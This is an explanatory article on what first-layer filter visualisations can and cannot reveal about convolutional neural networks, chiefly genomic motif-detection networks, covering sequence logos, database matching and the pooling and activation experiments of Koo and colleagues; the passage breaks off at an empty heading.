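# What first-layer filter visualisation cannot show about a neural network

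## What a first-layer filter is and how it is made into a picture

First-layer filter visualisation is a way of inspecting a trained convolutional neural network, a machine-learning model that researchers use to classify images, DNA sequences and other data in which position matters. Its first layer consists of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights that slide along the input and give a score at each position. Because these filters act on the raw input, researchers can draw each one in a form people can read. The drawing is a small image patch for a network that takes photographs and a short sequence pattern for one that takes DNA. Papers in both fields often print a panel of these drawings as evidence of what the network has learned.

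Much of the measured evidence on how useful the drawings are comes from genomics, particularly attempts to predict where transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes, and each kind prefers a short DNA pattern, called its motif. Biologists have catalogued many motifs independently of any network, so they can check a network's filters against them, whereas image researchers have no comparable catalogue of correct edges and textures.

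### From the input to a prediction

A DNA sequence is written with four letters (A, C, G and T, one for each nucleotide), and one-hot coding turns those letters into numbers that a network can use. Each position becomes a column of four entries, one per nucleotide, with a 1 for the nucleotide at that position and a 0 for the other three. A sequence of 1,000 nucleotides becomes a table with 4 rows and 1,000 columns. A colour image does not need this step because each pixel is already three numbers, for red, green and blue.

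A DNA filter of length k is a table with 4 rows and k columns. The network lays it over the first k positions of the input, multiplies each weight by the entry beneath it, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, then moves the filter one position along and repeats the sum. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, give the operation in a form that amounts to this:

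z(t, i) = σ( B(i) + Σⱼ Σₛ W(i, j, s) · x(t + s − 1, j) )

Here z(t, i) is the score of filter i at position t, x is the encoded input, j runs over the four nucleotides, s runs over the k columns of the filter, W holds the weights and B holds the bias. The activation function is σ, which in most of these networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A filter's scores at all positions, after the activation function, make up its feature map.

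For example, a filter might have three columns, with a weight of 2 for G in the first, T in the second and G in the third, a weight of −1 everywhere else, and a bias of 0. Each one-hot column of the sequence contains a single 1, so the score at each position is the sum of three weights, one from each filter column. On the sequence CACGTGAC, the filter fits at six positions and scores −3, 0, −3, 6, −3 and 0. After the ReLU, the feature map is 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the 6 is at the position where GTG begins.

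Biologists were scoring DNA in this way well before they used neural networks. A position weight matrix (PWM) is a table that scores each of the four nucleotides at each position of a motif, and a program slides it along a sequence and adds up the entries as above. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, write that one can think of each filter as a PWM. The arithmetic is the same, but the numbers come from different sources. A biologist derives a PWM from sites where a protein binds, while training sets a filter's weights, along with all the other weights in the network, to reduce the error of the final predictions. A single filter therefore need not hold a pattern that a biologist would recognise.

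After the first layer, most networks apply max-pooling, which keeps only the highest score within each window of a feature map. With windows of three, the toy feature map shrinks to 0, 6. The second number shows that a GTG began at one of the last three positions, but not at which one. A second convolutional layer then slides its own filters over the pooled feature maps, and further layers may follow. Finally, one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer below, turn the result into an output. For a binding problem, the output is typically the probability that the protein binds the sequence, or one such probability for each of several proteins.

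### Why the first layer is the readable one

A first-layer weight multiplies a part of the input that can be named, such as "G at the third position" or "red in the top left pixel", whereas a second-layer weight multiplies a number from a feature map. In the networks that Koo and Eddy trained, each of the 30 first-layer filters has 76 weights, arranged in 19 columns and 4 rows, with one row for each nucleotide. Each second-layer filter has 150 weights, arranged in 5 columns and 30 rows, with one row for each first-layer filter, so reading row 12 requires knowing what first-layer filter 12 responds to. Pooling makes second-layer filters even harder to read. With a window of 25, neighbouring columns stand for stretches of DNA that begin 25 nucleotides apart, and no weight refers to a letter at a definite place.

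The same obstacle exists for images. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) reproduces the second-layer weights of a small image classifier, 20 filters of 5 × 5 × 16. Sixteen channels cannot be displayed as red, green and blue, so the weights appear as grids of grey squares. A viewer can learn almost nothing from these grids without knowing what the sixteen incoming feature maps look like in terms of pixels.

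### Drawing the weights

The direct way to draw a first-layer filter is to plot its weights. Shahroudnejad justifies this by template matching. Among image patches of equal overall strength, the one that scores highest has the same pattern of values as the filter, so a picture of the weights also shows the filter's best match.

The standard example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, and each can be displayed as a colour image of 11 × 11 pixels. The images show edges at various angles and contrasts between opposing colours, such as blue against orange or pink against green. Shahroudnejad claims that the first layer of an image network always contains oriented edges, and opposing colours if the input is in colour, whatever the architecture or training data. If that is right, the edges cannot explain the difference between a network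 that sorts dog breeds and one that grades tumours.

The crudest way to read a DNA filter is to take the letter with the largest weight in each column. *WTKO-CNN* (Dey, 2026) includes this step for 64 filters of length 10, producing a ten-letter word for each. The method correctly reads the toy filter above as GTG. But it reads a column with weights of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for C as A, even though the filter scores the two letters almost equally.

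A fuller method converts all the weights into a table of frequencies and then into a PWM. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, describe this conversion and warn that if nothing constrains the weights during training, scaling problems can make the drawing exaggerate some sequences and understate others. Such problems can arise because different weights can produce the same predictions. Doubling all the weights and the bias of one filter, then halving the weights by which the next layer multiplies its feature map, leaves every prediction the same, since ReLU and max-pooling preserve the factor of two. One-hot input allows another change of this kind. Adding 1 to all twelve weights of the toy filter changes them from 2 and −1 to 3 and 0, but if its bias is also lowered to −3, the filter gives every piece of DNA the same score as before. The numbers in a drawing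 of raw weights are therefore partly arbitrary, and only the differences within a column, relative to those in the filter's other columns, show which sequences the filter responds to most strongly.

### Drawing the input pieces that fit

Genomics papers more often draw a filter from the sequences that activate it. Koo and Eddy slide the filter over every sequence in the test set (sequences held back from training) and find the highest activation in each. They discard sequences where that activation is below 70% of the largest value the filter could reach. From each remaining sequence, they take a filter-length piece of DNA at the peak, leaving out any piece cut short by the end of the sequence. They then align the pieces and calculate the share of A, C, G and T at each position.

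These shares lead to a PWM and to a sequence logo. For the PWM one divides each share by the share expected by chance, usually 0.25, and takes the logarithm to base 2. A letter found in half of the pieces scores 1, and a letter found in a quarter of them scores 0. The logo is the picture that papers print. It stacks the four letters at each position, and the height of the stack is the information content of that position in bits:

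I = 2 + Σ p(n) log₂ p(n)

The sum runs over the four nucleotides, p(n) is the share of nucleotide n, and the 2 is log₂ 4, the uncertainty about a letter when all four are equally likely. A letter that never occurs contributes nothing. If every piece has a G in the first column, p(G) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and I = 2 + 0 = 2 bits, the maximum, so the logo shows one tall G. If half of the pieces have A in the second column and half have T, each letter contributes 0.5 × (−1), the sum is −1, and I = 1 bit, which the two letters share. If all four letters are equally common in the third column, each contributes 0.25 × (−2), the sum is −2, and I = 0 bits, so the logo is blank there.

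This method avoids the arbitrary scale of the weights, because doubling a filter also doubles the maximum from which the cutoff is taken. Its weakness is that the logo describes the collected DNA, and so describes the filter only indirectly. If all four weights in a column are equal, the letter at that position makes no difference to the score. The logo will still show a tall C there if the test sequences nearly always carry a C at that place beside the motif.

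The cutoff is also a choice. Koo and Eddy use 70%. *ExplaiNN*, which presents a genomic network built for interpretability, uses 50%, and *DeepGeSeq*, which presents a software library for sequence models, uses 90%. The rules for collecting pieces also differ. Koo and Eddy take at most one piece from each test sequence, while *ExplaiNN* takes every piece above the cutoff, but only from sequences that the network predicted correctly.

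The choice of cutoff can change the logo considerably, as the toy filter shows. Its maximum score is 6, for GTG, and one wrong letter halves the score to 3. At a cutoff of 70% or 90%, only GTG qualifies, and the logo has three columns of 2 bits each. At 50%, the nine pieces with one wrong letter qualify too. In random DNA the ten qualifying pieces are equally common, so the preferred letter in each column has a share of 0.7 and each of the others a share of 0.1, which gives 0.64 bits per column. The same twelve weights therefore look like a sharp motif at the higher cutoffs and a vague preference at 50%. Real filters are longer and have more graded weights, so the effect is smoother, but a lower cutoff still tends to make the letters shorter.

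### Matching a picture to a known motif

Researchers give a logo a biological meaning by matching it to a known motif. They usually search JASPAR, a public database of transcription factor motifs, with Tomtom, a program that compares one motif with every motif in a database. As Lanchantin and colleagues describe it, Tomtom also tries the reverse complements (the same site as it reads on the opposite DNA strand, so that GTCA becomes TGAC) and returns the significant matches, ranked by p-value. Researchers then label the filter according to its match. *ExplaiNN*, for instance, calls a part of its network "SOX-like" if the PWM of that part's filter resembles the motifs of the SOX family of transcription factors.

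Papers use different thresholds for a significant match. Koo and Eddy accept matches up to an E-value of 0.1, at which chance alone would produce one match this good in every ten searches of the whole database. *ExplaiNN* sets a q-value of 0.05, which limits the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones to 5%. Dey reports a p-value below 0.05, which is a much weaker criterion if it is not corrected for multiple comparisons. An uncorrected p-value refers to a single comparison, so a meaningless filter would match about 40 motifs in a database of 800 at that level. The number of filters that match known motifs therefore depends on both the activation cutoff and the matching threshold, and such counts cannot be compared directly across papers.

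### From image networks to genomics

Genomics adopted convolutional networks from computer vision, along with the habit of displaying first-layer filters. In *Genomics enters the deep learning era*, Routhier and Mozziconacci (2022) credit two early models, DeepBind (2015) and Basset (2016), with introducing the filter-to-motif method. DeepBind predicted which DNA and RNA sequences a given protein binds. It had a single convolutional layer, so its developers could trace each filter's strongest activation directly to a piece of the input and build a motif from such pieces.

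The procedure worked less well on deeper networks. Lanchantin and colleagues applied it to their own convolutional networks, trained on real binding data, and compared the extracted pieces with the JASPAR motif for each protein. On average, the pieces matched the motif in about 173 of 500 bound sequences. Pieces chosen by a gradient-based score for each nucleotide matched in about 244.

The method spread anyway. Routhier and Mozziconacci describe a network for DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, in which 17 of 128 first-layer filters corresponded to transcription factors involved in methylation and 13 more resembled the motifs of enzymes involved in it. They say the method's main drawback is that the biologically important patterns may not be in the first layer, since training may distribute them across all the layers.

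The practice is still current. The review by Wang and colleagues lists it among the interpretation methods of Puffin (2024), INTERACT (2025) and EpiVerse (2025), three models of gene regulation and genome folding. The last two combine convolutional layers with a transformer. In 2026 Dey trained a two-layer network to distinguish accessible DNA in normal mouse cells from accessible DNA in mouse cells that lack a particular gene. Dey trained the network five times, kept the sequence patterns that recurred in several runs and matched them to motifs in JASPAR. In one of three datasets the filters matched motifs of the AP-1 family of transcription factors, which includes FOS and JUN, and Dey concluded that the network learns biologically meaningful features. The matches are plausible, since AP-1 is known to interact with the protein missing from those cells. But the network pools over windows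 of 2, a setting that produced mostly fragments of motifs in Koo and Eddy's experiments.

*Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, which describes a toolkit that can draw filters, warns that Tomtom can mislabel them and recommends using the drawings mainly as a source of hypotheses. Koo and Eddy's discussion has the fullest list of objections. They argue that a match in a motif database does not reliably show that a filter has learned something relevant to the task. Even when a filter holds a whole motif, they argue, it does not show how the network combines that motif with others, how much the motif matters to the predictions or, if the network makes several predictions at once, which of them it affects. They add that filters with unrecognisable pictures may have little influence in the network, and that measuring this was still an open problem when they wrote.

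## Whole features and partial features in the first layer

A neural network can detect a DNA motif in two ways. In a whole-motif (localist) representation, one first-layer filter responds to the full pattern, and its logo resembles the motif in the database. In a partial-motif (distributed) representation, several first-layer filters each respond to a fragment, and later layers combine the fragments. A picture of the first layer shows the full motif only in the whole-motif case.

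A network can make accurate predictions without learning whole motifs in its first layer. Koo and Eddy point to an earlier genomic network whose filters were only 8 letters long, shorter than many real motifs, but which performed about as well as networks with filters of 19 letters or more. They conclude that whether a filter learns a whole motif or a fragment depends largely on what the later layers can do with fragments.

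### Two filters and three sites

Koo and Eddy begin with a toy case. A sequence of 60 letters contains three sites, CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N stands for any letter. The network has two first-layer filters, one for GTG and one for CAC. All three sites contain both fragments and differ only in the fragments' order and spacing, which the second layer has to recover from the pooled feature maps.

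Suppose each feature map records a match at the position where the three letters begin, and max-pooling uses windows of 3. In CACGTG, the GTG begins three positions after the CAC, so the two matches fall in neighbouring windows wherever the site lies, with CAC first. GTGCAC gives the reverse order. In CACNNNGTG, the matches are six positions apart, which leaves one window between them. A second-layer filter with three columns can separate these cases. To detect CACGTG, it needs positive weights for CAC in its first column and GTG in its second. To detect CACNNNGTG, it needs the positive weight for GTG in its third column instead.

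With windows of 20 letters, the difference disappears. Two matches three positions apart share a window in 17 of the 20 alignments, and two matches six positions apart do so in 14. The pooled feature maps then contain one high score for GTG and one for CAC in the same window, whichever of the three sites produced them. Unrelated fragments can produce the same scores. In random DNA, about a quarter of 20-letter windows contain a GTG and about a quarter contain a CAC, so roughly one in sixteen contains both. A random sequence of 200 letters has ten such windows, so it has a nearly even chance of appearing to contain a site.

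Small windows can also leave ambiguities. Koo and Eddy note that CACNGTG could activate the second-layer filter meant for CACGTG. Its two fragments are four positions apart, so they fall in neighbouring windows in two of three alignments. A network can resolve such ambiguities by storing more of each site in a single filter or by using additional filters.

### Why training can stop at a fragment

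The toy case shows that fragments can be enough, but it doesn't explain why a network would learn only fragments when its filters have room for more. Koo and Eddy attribute this to training, which repeatedly calculates the gradient of the prediction error (how fast the error changes as each weight changes) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When the error cannot fall much further, the gradients approach zero and the weights stop changing.

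Suppose a network can classify its sequences accurately only by detecting the right motifs. If the second layer can assemble CACGTG from CAC and GTG, the error becomes small while the first-layer filters still hold three letters each. Extending the first filter from CAC to CACGTG would then barely reduce the error, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. If large pooling windows prevent the second layer from assembling the motif, the error stays high, and the gradients keep pushing the first-layer filters towards longer patterns until those filters can distinguish the classes by themselves.

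On this account, a filter learns as much of a motif as the rest of the network needs. Even with large windows, a filter may therefore learn only part of a motif, since training also stops once the first layer holds enough of each motif to separate the classes.

### The experiment with planted motifs

To test the explanation, Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted between one and five motifs in each. They took the motifs of 12 transcription factors from JASPAR, including the reverse complements, and kept at least one letter between neighbouring motifs. The network made 12 yes-or-no predictions for each sequence, one per transcription factor. They used 70% of the sequences for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each network and 20% for the final test. The labels contain a few errors because they do not count motifs that arise by chance in the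 random DNA.

Each network had 30 first-layer filters of length 19, followed by 128 second-layer filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and 12 outputs. Koo and Eddy varied the first pooling window from 1, which means no pooling, to 100. They adjusted the second window so that the product of the two was always 100, which kept the input to the fully connected layer the same size. They named each network after its first window, so CNN-25 pools over 25 positions after the first layer and over 4 after the second. They trained each design five times.

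They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AU-ROC). This is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sequence with the motif above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then drew the first-layer filters and used Tomtom to search JASPAR for matches. Because they had planted the motifs, they could also count how many filters matched a motif relevant to the task.

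| Network | AU-ROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| CNN-2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| CNN-4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| CNN-10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| CNN-25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| CNN-50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| CNN-100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

Accuracy barely changes with the pooling window, but the filters change completely between windows of 4 and 10. CNN-1 and CNN-25 have accuracies of 0.972 and 0.973, yet 98% of CNN-25's filters match a planted motif, compared with 0.7% of CNN-1's (one filter out of 150 over the five training runs). Someone who saw only the first-layer pictures would conclude that CNN-1 had failed to learn the task.

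### Changing what the later layers can assemble

Pooling could affect the filters in some way unrelated to assembly, so Koo and Eddy also changed other parts of the network. In the most direct test, they kept the pooling in CNN-2, whose first layer held almost no whole motifs, and shortened the second-layer filters from 5 columns to 1. Each of these filters then read only one pooled position at a time and could not detect whether GTG followed CAC in the next window. The share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 74.7%, while the AU-ROC hardly moved, from 0.966 to 0.969. Changing the second layer therefore greatly changed what the first-layer filters showed, even though the first-layer design and pooling stayed the same and accuracy barely changed.

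Pooling windows usually do not overlap, so larger windows also produce shorter feature maps. To separate these two effects, Koo and Eddy built another control network with windows of 50 that start only 2 positions apart. It has feature maps as long as CNN-2's and the same number of weights. In this network, 89.3% of the filters matched a planted motif. The result therefore depends on each pooled score being able to come from anywhere in a stretch of 50 positions, rather than on shorter feature maps. This comparison is less clean than the previous one because accuracy also fell, to 0.921.

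Filter length had less influence than researchers often assume, and long filters do not ensure whole motifs. Koo and Eddy shortened the first-layer filters from 19 letters to 9. With a pooling window of 25, 98.0% of the short filters matched a planted motif, but with a window of 4 only 3.3% did. Some of those matches were partial, because the motifs of MEF2A, SRF, STAT1 and CEBPB are longer than 9 letters. A filter can therefore have a Tomtom match even if it is missing one end of the motif.

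Filters of length 3 are an extreme case, since they can detect only fragments of motifs. With a pooling window of 2, the network still reached an AU-ROC of 0.968. With a window of 50, its AU-ROC fell to 0.648 because the later layers could not assemble the fragments into whole motifs.

### Where the whole motifs are

Because CNN-1 classifies so well, the motifs should appear somewhere after its first layer. It has no pooling between its two convolutional layers to obscure positions, so Koo and Eddy could collect and align the pieces of DNA that activated its second-layer filters in the usual way. Of the 128 second-layer filters, 84.7% matched a planted motif.

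They then inserted another convolutional layer without pooling, so that the first large pooling window came after the third layer. The whole motifs now appeared in the third layer, where 89.1% of filters matched a planted motif, compared with 0% in the first layer and 0.6% in the second. Each second-layer filter in this network covers 23 letters of DNA, just as in CNN-1, so it had room for the same motifs. It held fragments instead because the third layer could still assemble them. Adding a later layer can thus move readable patterns out of a layer that held them before.

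Recurrent layers seem to have a similar effect. A recurrent layer reads its input in order and carries information from each position to the next, so it can combine patterns that are far apart. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Deep Learning Architectures for Prediction of DNA/RNA Sequence Binding* (2019) compared the filters of DeepBind, which has no recurrent layer, with those of ECBLSTM, which has one. DeepBind's filters matched known motifs well. The pieces of DNA that activated them clustered in the middle of the bound sequences, where the binding experiments had located the protein, while those that activated ECBLSTM's filters were spread evenly along the sequences. The comparison did not use planted motifs, but the positions are some independent evidence that the recurrent network's filters respond to something other than the binding site.

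Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, trained convolutional networks with added recurrent layers, attention layers or both on the planted-motif task. Attention layers let the network combine information from any pair of positions. With a pooling window of 24 after a single convolutional layer, the filters learned whole motifs regardless of which layers came after. With small windows and the usual ReLU activation, far fewer filters learned whole motifs. Ghotra and colleagues conclude that how readable the filters were depended more on the initial convolution and pooling than on the choice of attention layers. They report only the three most accurate of ten training runs for each design, because some of the deepest networks failed to train.

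### When one motif is enough

Large pooling windows encourage filters to learn whole motifs, but only the motifs that the network needs. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs via information maximization*, Lee and Koo (2021) constructed a task that a network could solve by detecting only the SRF motif. Every positive sequence contained SRF and one to three motifs from a pool of five others, and the negative sequences were shuffled versions of the positive ones.

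Lee and Koo trained a version of CNN-25 with 64 first-layer filters on this task. Although CNN-25's pooling favours whole motifs, only 38.3% of the filters matched one of the six planted motifs. The network concentrated on SRF, as the gradient explanation predicts. The other five motifs were present in the data and associated with the positive class, but detecting them would have reduced the error very little.

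They also trained the same type of network without class labels, using an objective that rewards agreement between a summary of the whole sequence and the first-layer scores along it. The share of filters that matched a planted motif rose to 91.3%. The filters could therefore hold all six motifs, but training on the labels had left most of them out. On a version of Koo and Eddy's task with 11 motifs, changing the objective raised the share in CNN-4 from 26.3% to 92.9%. Pooling strongly affects what the first layer learns under ordinary training, but it is not the only influence. Koo and Eddy mention regularisation (penalties and other measures that restrain the weights) and the optimisation algorithm as other possible ones.

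A motif may therefore be missing from the first-layer pictures for at least two reasons. The network may assemble it in a later layer, as CNN-1 does, or it may not use the motif at all because another pattern already separates the classes. The difference matters in a biological study because a researcher looking for the proteins involved in opening a stretch of DNA could miss several of them if one motif were enough for the prediction.

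### Matches to motifs that are not in the data

The opposite error is to find a motif that the network did not learn. In CNN-1, 24.0% of the filters matched some motif in JASPAR, but only 0.7% matched one of the planted motifs that defined the task. Someone naming filters by their matches would have named about 7 of the 30 filters in an average run after a transcription factor, and nearly all of those names would have been wrong. In CNN-4, 45.3% of the filters matched something and 12.7% matched a planted motif, so more than two thirds of the matched filters matched no planted motif. In CNN-25, the two shares were nearly equal, at 98.7% and 98.0%.

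Chance can account for only part of this. At Koo and Eddy's threshold, an E-value of 0.1, searches with 30 meaningless filters would produce about 3 matches on average. The rest probably arise because fragments are real patterns that occur in more than one motif. A filter that holds four or five letters of a planted motif can resemble the core of another protein's motif, and Tomtom may report that motif as a significant match.

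Later experiments reproduced the problem. In Lee and Koo's CNN-4, with 128 filters and ordinary training, 26.3% of filters matched a planted motif and 27.4% matched other motifs in JASPAR, so about half of the matches were false. In their task with the dominant SRF motif, 17.3% of CNN-25's filters matched motifs outside the planted set, so large pooling windows do not always prevent false matches.

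These results weaken the case for validating a network by its database matches, a common practice, since a quarter of CNN-1's filters would have counted as such evidence. The objection applies less to some networks. In CNN-25 on the original task, nearly every match was correct. But the share of false matches is known only where someone has planted the motifs. For a network trained on real DNA, a researcher can use the pooling windows and the later layers to judge whether the first-layer filters are likely to have learned whole motifs. Isolated matches in a network with small windows are weak evidence.

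### Real sequences

Planted motifs make the counting possible but simplify the biology. Koo and Eddy assumed that a protein binds wherever one fixed pattern occurs, whereas binding in cells also depends on neighbouring proteins and other features of the DNA. They therefore repeated the comparison on human DNA, using data from ChIP-seq experiments, which locate where on the genome a given protein is attached. They selected 1,000-letter sequences bound by at least one of the same 12 transcription factors, and used 270,382 for training and 23,768 for testing.

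Nobody knows the complete set of relevant patterns in these sequences, so Koo and Eddy counted a filter as relevant if it matched the known motif of one of the 12 proteins. The main result held, with 2.0% of first-layer filters matching a relevant motif in CNN-1 and 74.7% in CNN-25. In CNN-1's second layer, 62.5% of filters matched one, so this network too assembled many motifs after the first layer. The boundary was less sharp than in the synthetic data. In CNN-4, 50.7% of first-layer filters matched a relevant motif, whereas only 12.7% had matched a planted motif in the synthetic task.

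A filter outside the relevant group may still be useful. Real sequences also contain sites for proteins other than the 12, and a network may use those sites because the other proteins often bind nearby. The 74.7% for CNN-25 is the share of its filters that match an expected list, and does not imply that the remaining quarter learned nothing useful.

The networks with partial motifs were slightly more accurate on the real data. CNN-1 had an AU-ROC of 0.918, compared with 0.903 for CNN-25. The gap was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to correct detection when positive cases are rare. CNN-1 scored 0.626 and CNN-25 scored 0.580. Koo and Eddy attribute the difference to the number of patterns each network can represent. When each filter holds one motif, 30 filters can detect at most 30 patterns, but a network that combines fragments can form many more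 from the same filters. CNN-25 with 30 filters had difficulty with the motifs of Arid3, SP1 and STAT1, all of which appeared in CNN-1's second layer.

Increasing the number of first-layer filters to 120 removed the gap. CNN-25 then found the three missing motifs and reached an AU-ROC of 0.920 and a precision-recall area of 0.637, slightly above CNN-1 with 30 filters. Koo and Eddy did not give CNN-1 the same increase, so this does not show that whole-motif networks are generally as accurate as partial-motif ones. Their match figures for the enlarged networks on real DNA are identical to those for the synthetic task, apparently because of a copying error, so only the accuracy figures are informative. On the synthetic task, where 30 filters were already enough, some of the added filters learned no motif.

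When accuracy is the main aim, there is thus a reason to accept partial features in the first layer, and most genomic networks combine long filters with small pooling windows. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, still argue for replacing the standard convolutional design, partly because it disperses information across filters and layers.

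### Changing the activation function

Large pooling windows make the first layer readable, but they discard information that a deep network could use. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) made the first layer readable without large pooling windows. They replaced its ReLU with the exponential function, which turns a score x into eˣ, and kept ReLU in all later layers.

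The GTG filter from the earlier example gives GTG a score of 6 and a piece with one wrong letter a score of 3. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so the exact match is twice as strong as the near miss. The exponential turns them into about 403 and 20, so the exact match is about twenty times as strong. The exponential also makes any high score on irrelevant DNA very large.

Koo and Ploenzke argue that later layers in a ReLU network can correct for noisy first-layer scores, but are much less able to do so when an exponential activation has amplified the noise, because ReLU layers only scale their inputs in proportion. To predict accurately, a network with this activation needs first-layer filters whose scores stay low on background DNA and rise only at useful patterns. Longer patterns meet this condition better because they occur less often by chance. A given three-letter fragment occurs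 about three times in 200 random letters, whereas a given six-letter pattern occurs about once in 4,096 positions.

They tested the idea on Koo and Eddy's planted-motif task with three networks, each with 32 first-layer filters of length 19. CNN-2 and CNN-50 resembled the earlier designs, and CNN-deep had four convolutional layers with small pooling windows. They trained each combination of network and activation function ten times. With exponential activation, 93.8% of the filters in CNN-2 and 95.3% of those in CNN-deep matched a planted motif. With most other activation functions, almost none of the filters in these two networks did, although the networks' accuracy was similar. With softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, 36.6% of the filters in CNN-2 matched something in JASPAR, but mostly motifs irrelevant to the task.

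The filters also became better at locating motifs. Koo and Ploenzke compared the highest filter score in each stretch that contained a planted motif with the highest score in each stretch without one. For CNN-deep, the average AU-ROC was 0.889 with exponential activation and 0.391 with ReLU, where 0.5 is chance. Scanning with the PWMs of the planted motifs gave 0.884. Results varied widely between individual sequences, but on average the exponential filters were about as useful for finding sites as the correct motifs.

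The steepness of the exponential does not explain the effect by itself, because a ReLU with a slope of 400 did not produce whole motifs. When Koo and Ploenzke shifted and rescaled other functions to resemble the exponential for scores between −4 and 4, the filters learned motifs about as well as with the exponential. When they altered the exponential to resemble ReLU, the matches declined sharply in CNN-2 and CNN-deep but not in CNN-50, where the large pooling window still favoured whole motifs. They suspect that the important property is a sharp bend away from zero, which lets the network suppress background scores and amplify the rest, but they leave open exactly how much each property contributes.

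On real DNA, the improvement was large but less complete. Koo and Ploenzke trained bigger versions of the networks on ChIP-seq data for the same 12 proteins. In CNN-deep, exponential activation raised the share of filters that matched one of the proteins' motifs from 1.1% to 58.4%, and the share that matched anything in JASPAR from 25.9% to 85.9%. Some of the remaining filters resembled motifs of other proteins, such as GATA1 and CTCF, and these recurred in all ten training runs. Recurrence makes an accidental match less likely but does not prove that the proteins affect binding at those places.

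They also changed the first activation from ReLU to exponential in Basset, a network with 300 first-layer filters that predicts which DNA is accessible in 164 cell types. The share of filters with a JASPAR match rose from 37.0% to 61.7%, while the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.489. The comparison uses only one training run for each version. It also counts a match to any motif in the database, so it cannot separate correct matches from false ones.

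Ghotra and colleagues found that the exponential activation also helped in networks with recurrent and attention layers, provided the pooling windows were small. With a window of 24, the filters already learned whole motifs under ReLU, and the exponential brought no gain. Later work, including *ExplaiNN*, has adopted the exponential. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* uses both a shallow whole-motif design and a deep partial-motif one, each with ReLU and exponential versions. The exponential shares a drawback with large pooling windows, which is that whole-motif filters limit the number and length of the patterns in the first layer. Filters that learn fragments allow later layers to form many more combinations.

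### Why the distinction matters more for DNA than for images

Koo and Eddy point out that the first layer has a different role in image recognition than in genomics. In photographs, the low-level features are edges and textures, which reveal little about the content, and the shapes of objects appear in higher layers. In regulatory DNA, the motifs that biologists usually want to find are themselves low-level features. Higher layers may represent how those motifs interact.

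The difference affects how viewers interpret a missing pattern. An 11 × 11 filter in AlexNet covers a tiny part of a photograph, so viewers don't expect it to show a dog and understand that later layers must assemble one from simpler features such as edges. Similarly, the small pooling windows common in genomic networks let later layers build motifs out of fragments. But a 19-letter DNA filter is long enough for most common motifs, so viewers can easily make the mistake of assuming that any motif the network has learned will appear in a first-layer filter.

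## How the network combines features into a prediction

Even if every first-layer filter held a complete motif and every logo matched the right entry in JASPAR, the pictures would show which patterns the network can detect but not how those patterns affect the prediction. The prediction might depend on two motifs appearing together, on either one appearing, or on one appearing without the other. This rule, which Koo and Eddy found missing from the pictures, depends on the later layers, so researchers have to examine those layers or test how the output responds to chosen sequences.

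### Different rules from the same two filters

We can prove this with a very small network. Suppose we lower the bias of the GTG filter from the earlier example, which has weights of 2 and −1, from 0 to −5. An exact match now scores 6 − 5 = 1. A piece with one wrong letter scores 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Max-pooling over the whole sequence then gives a single number, a, which is 1 if the sequence contains GTG and 0 otherwise. A similar filter for CAC gives a second number, b.

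The next layer has three ReLU units. Two of them pass on a and b unchanged, which is possible because neither number is ever negative. The remaining unit computes

r = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is a weighted sum of a, b and r. With weights of 0, 0 and 1, it equals r, which is the rule AND. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 give OR, and weights of 1, 1 and −2 give exclusive OR (one motif or the other but not both).

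| a (GTG) | b (CAC) | r | AND: r | OR: a + b − r | Exclusive OR: a + b − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three networks have identical filters, so their first-layer logos are identical too. They differ only in the weights of the output layer, but they predict different effects for the same mutation. If a sequence contains both motifs and a mutation destroys the CAC, the output of the AND network falls from 1 to 0, the output of the OR network stays at 1, and the output of the exclusive-OR network rises from 0 to 1. A biologist therefore couldn't use the logos to find out whether the mutation matters.

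Nor are these three rules special. Write f(a, b) for any rule that assigns an output to each of the four cases. The same three units can compute it, because

f(a, b) = f(0, 0) + [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] a + [f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] b + [f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)] r

Two filters that each detect a motif are compatible with 16 different yes-or-no rules, because there are 16 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four cases (neither motif, only the first, only the second, or both). The interaction between the motifs is the output for both motifs minus the output expected from adding their separate effects. It equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for exclusive OR, and 0 if the effects add up.

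The training data may not determine the rule either. If every training sequence contains both GTG and CAC or neither, AND and OR fit the data equally well, and the network's answer for a sequence with only one of them depends on chance details of training. Koo and Eddy's planted-motif task cannot show which rule a network learns, because each of its 12 answers depends on a single transcription factor's motif, and a network can solve it without relating one whole motif to another.

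### Order and spacing

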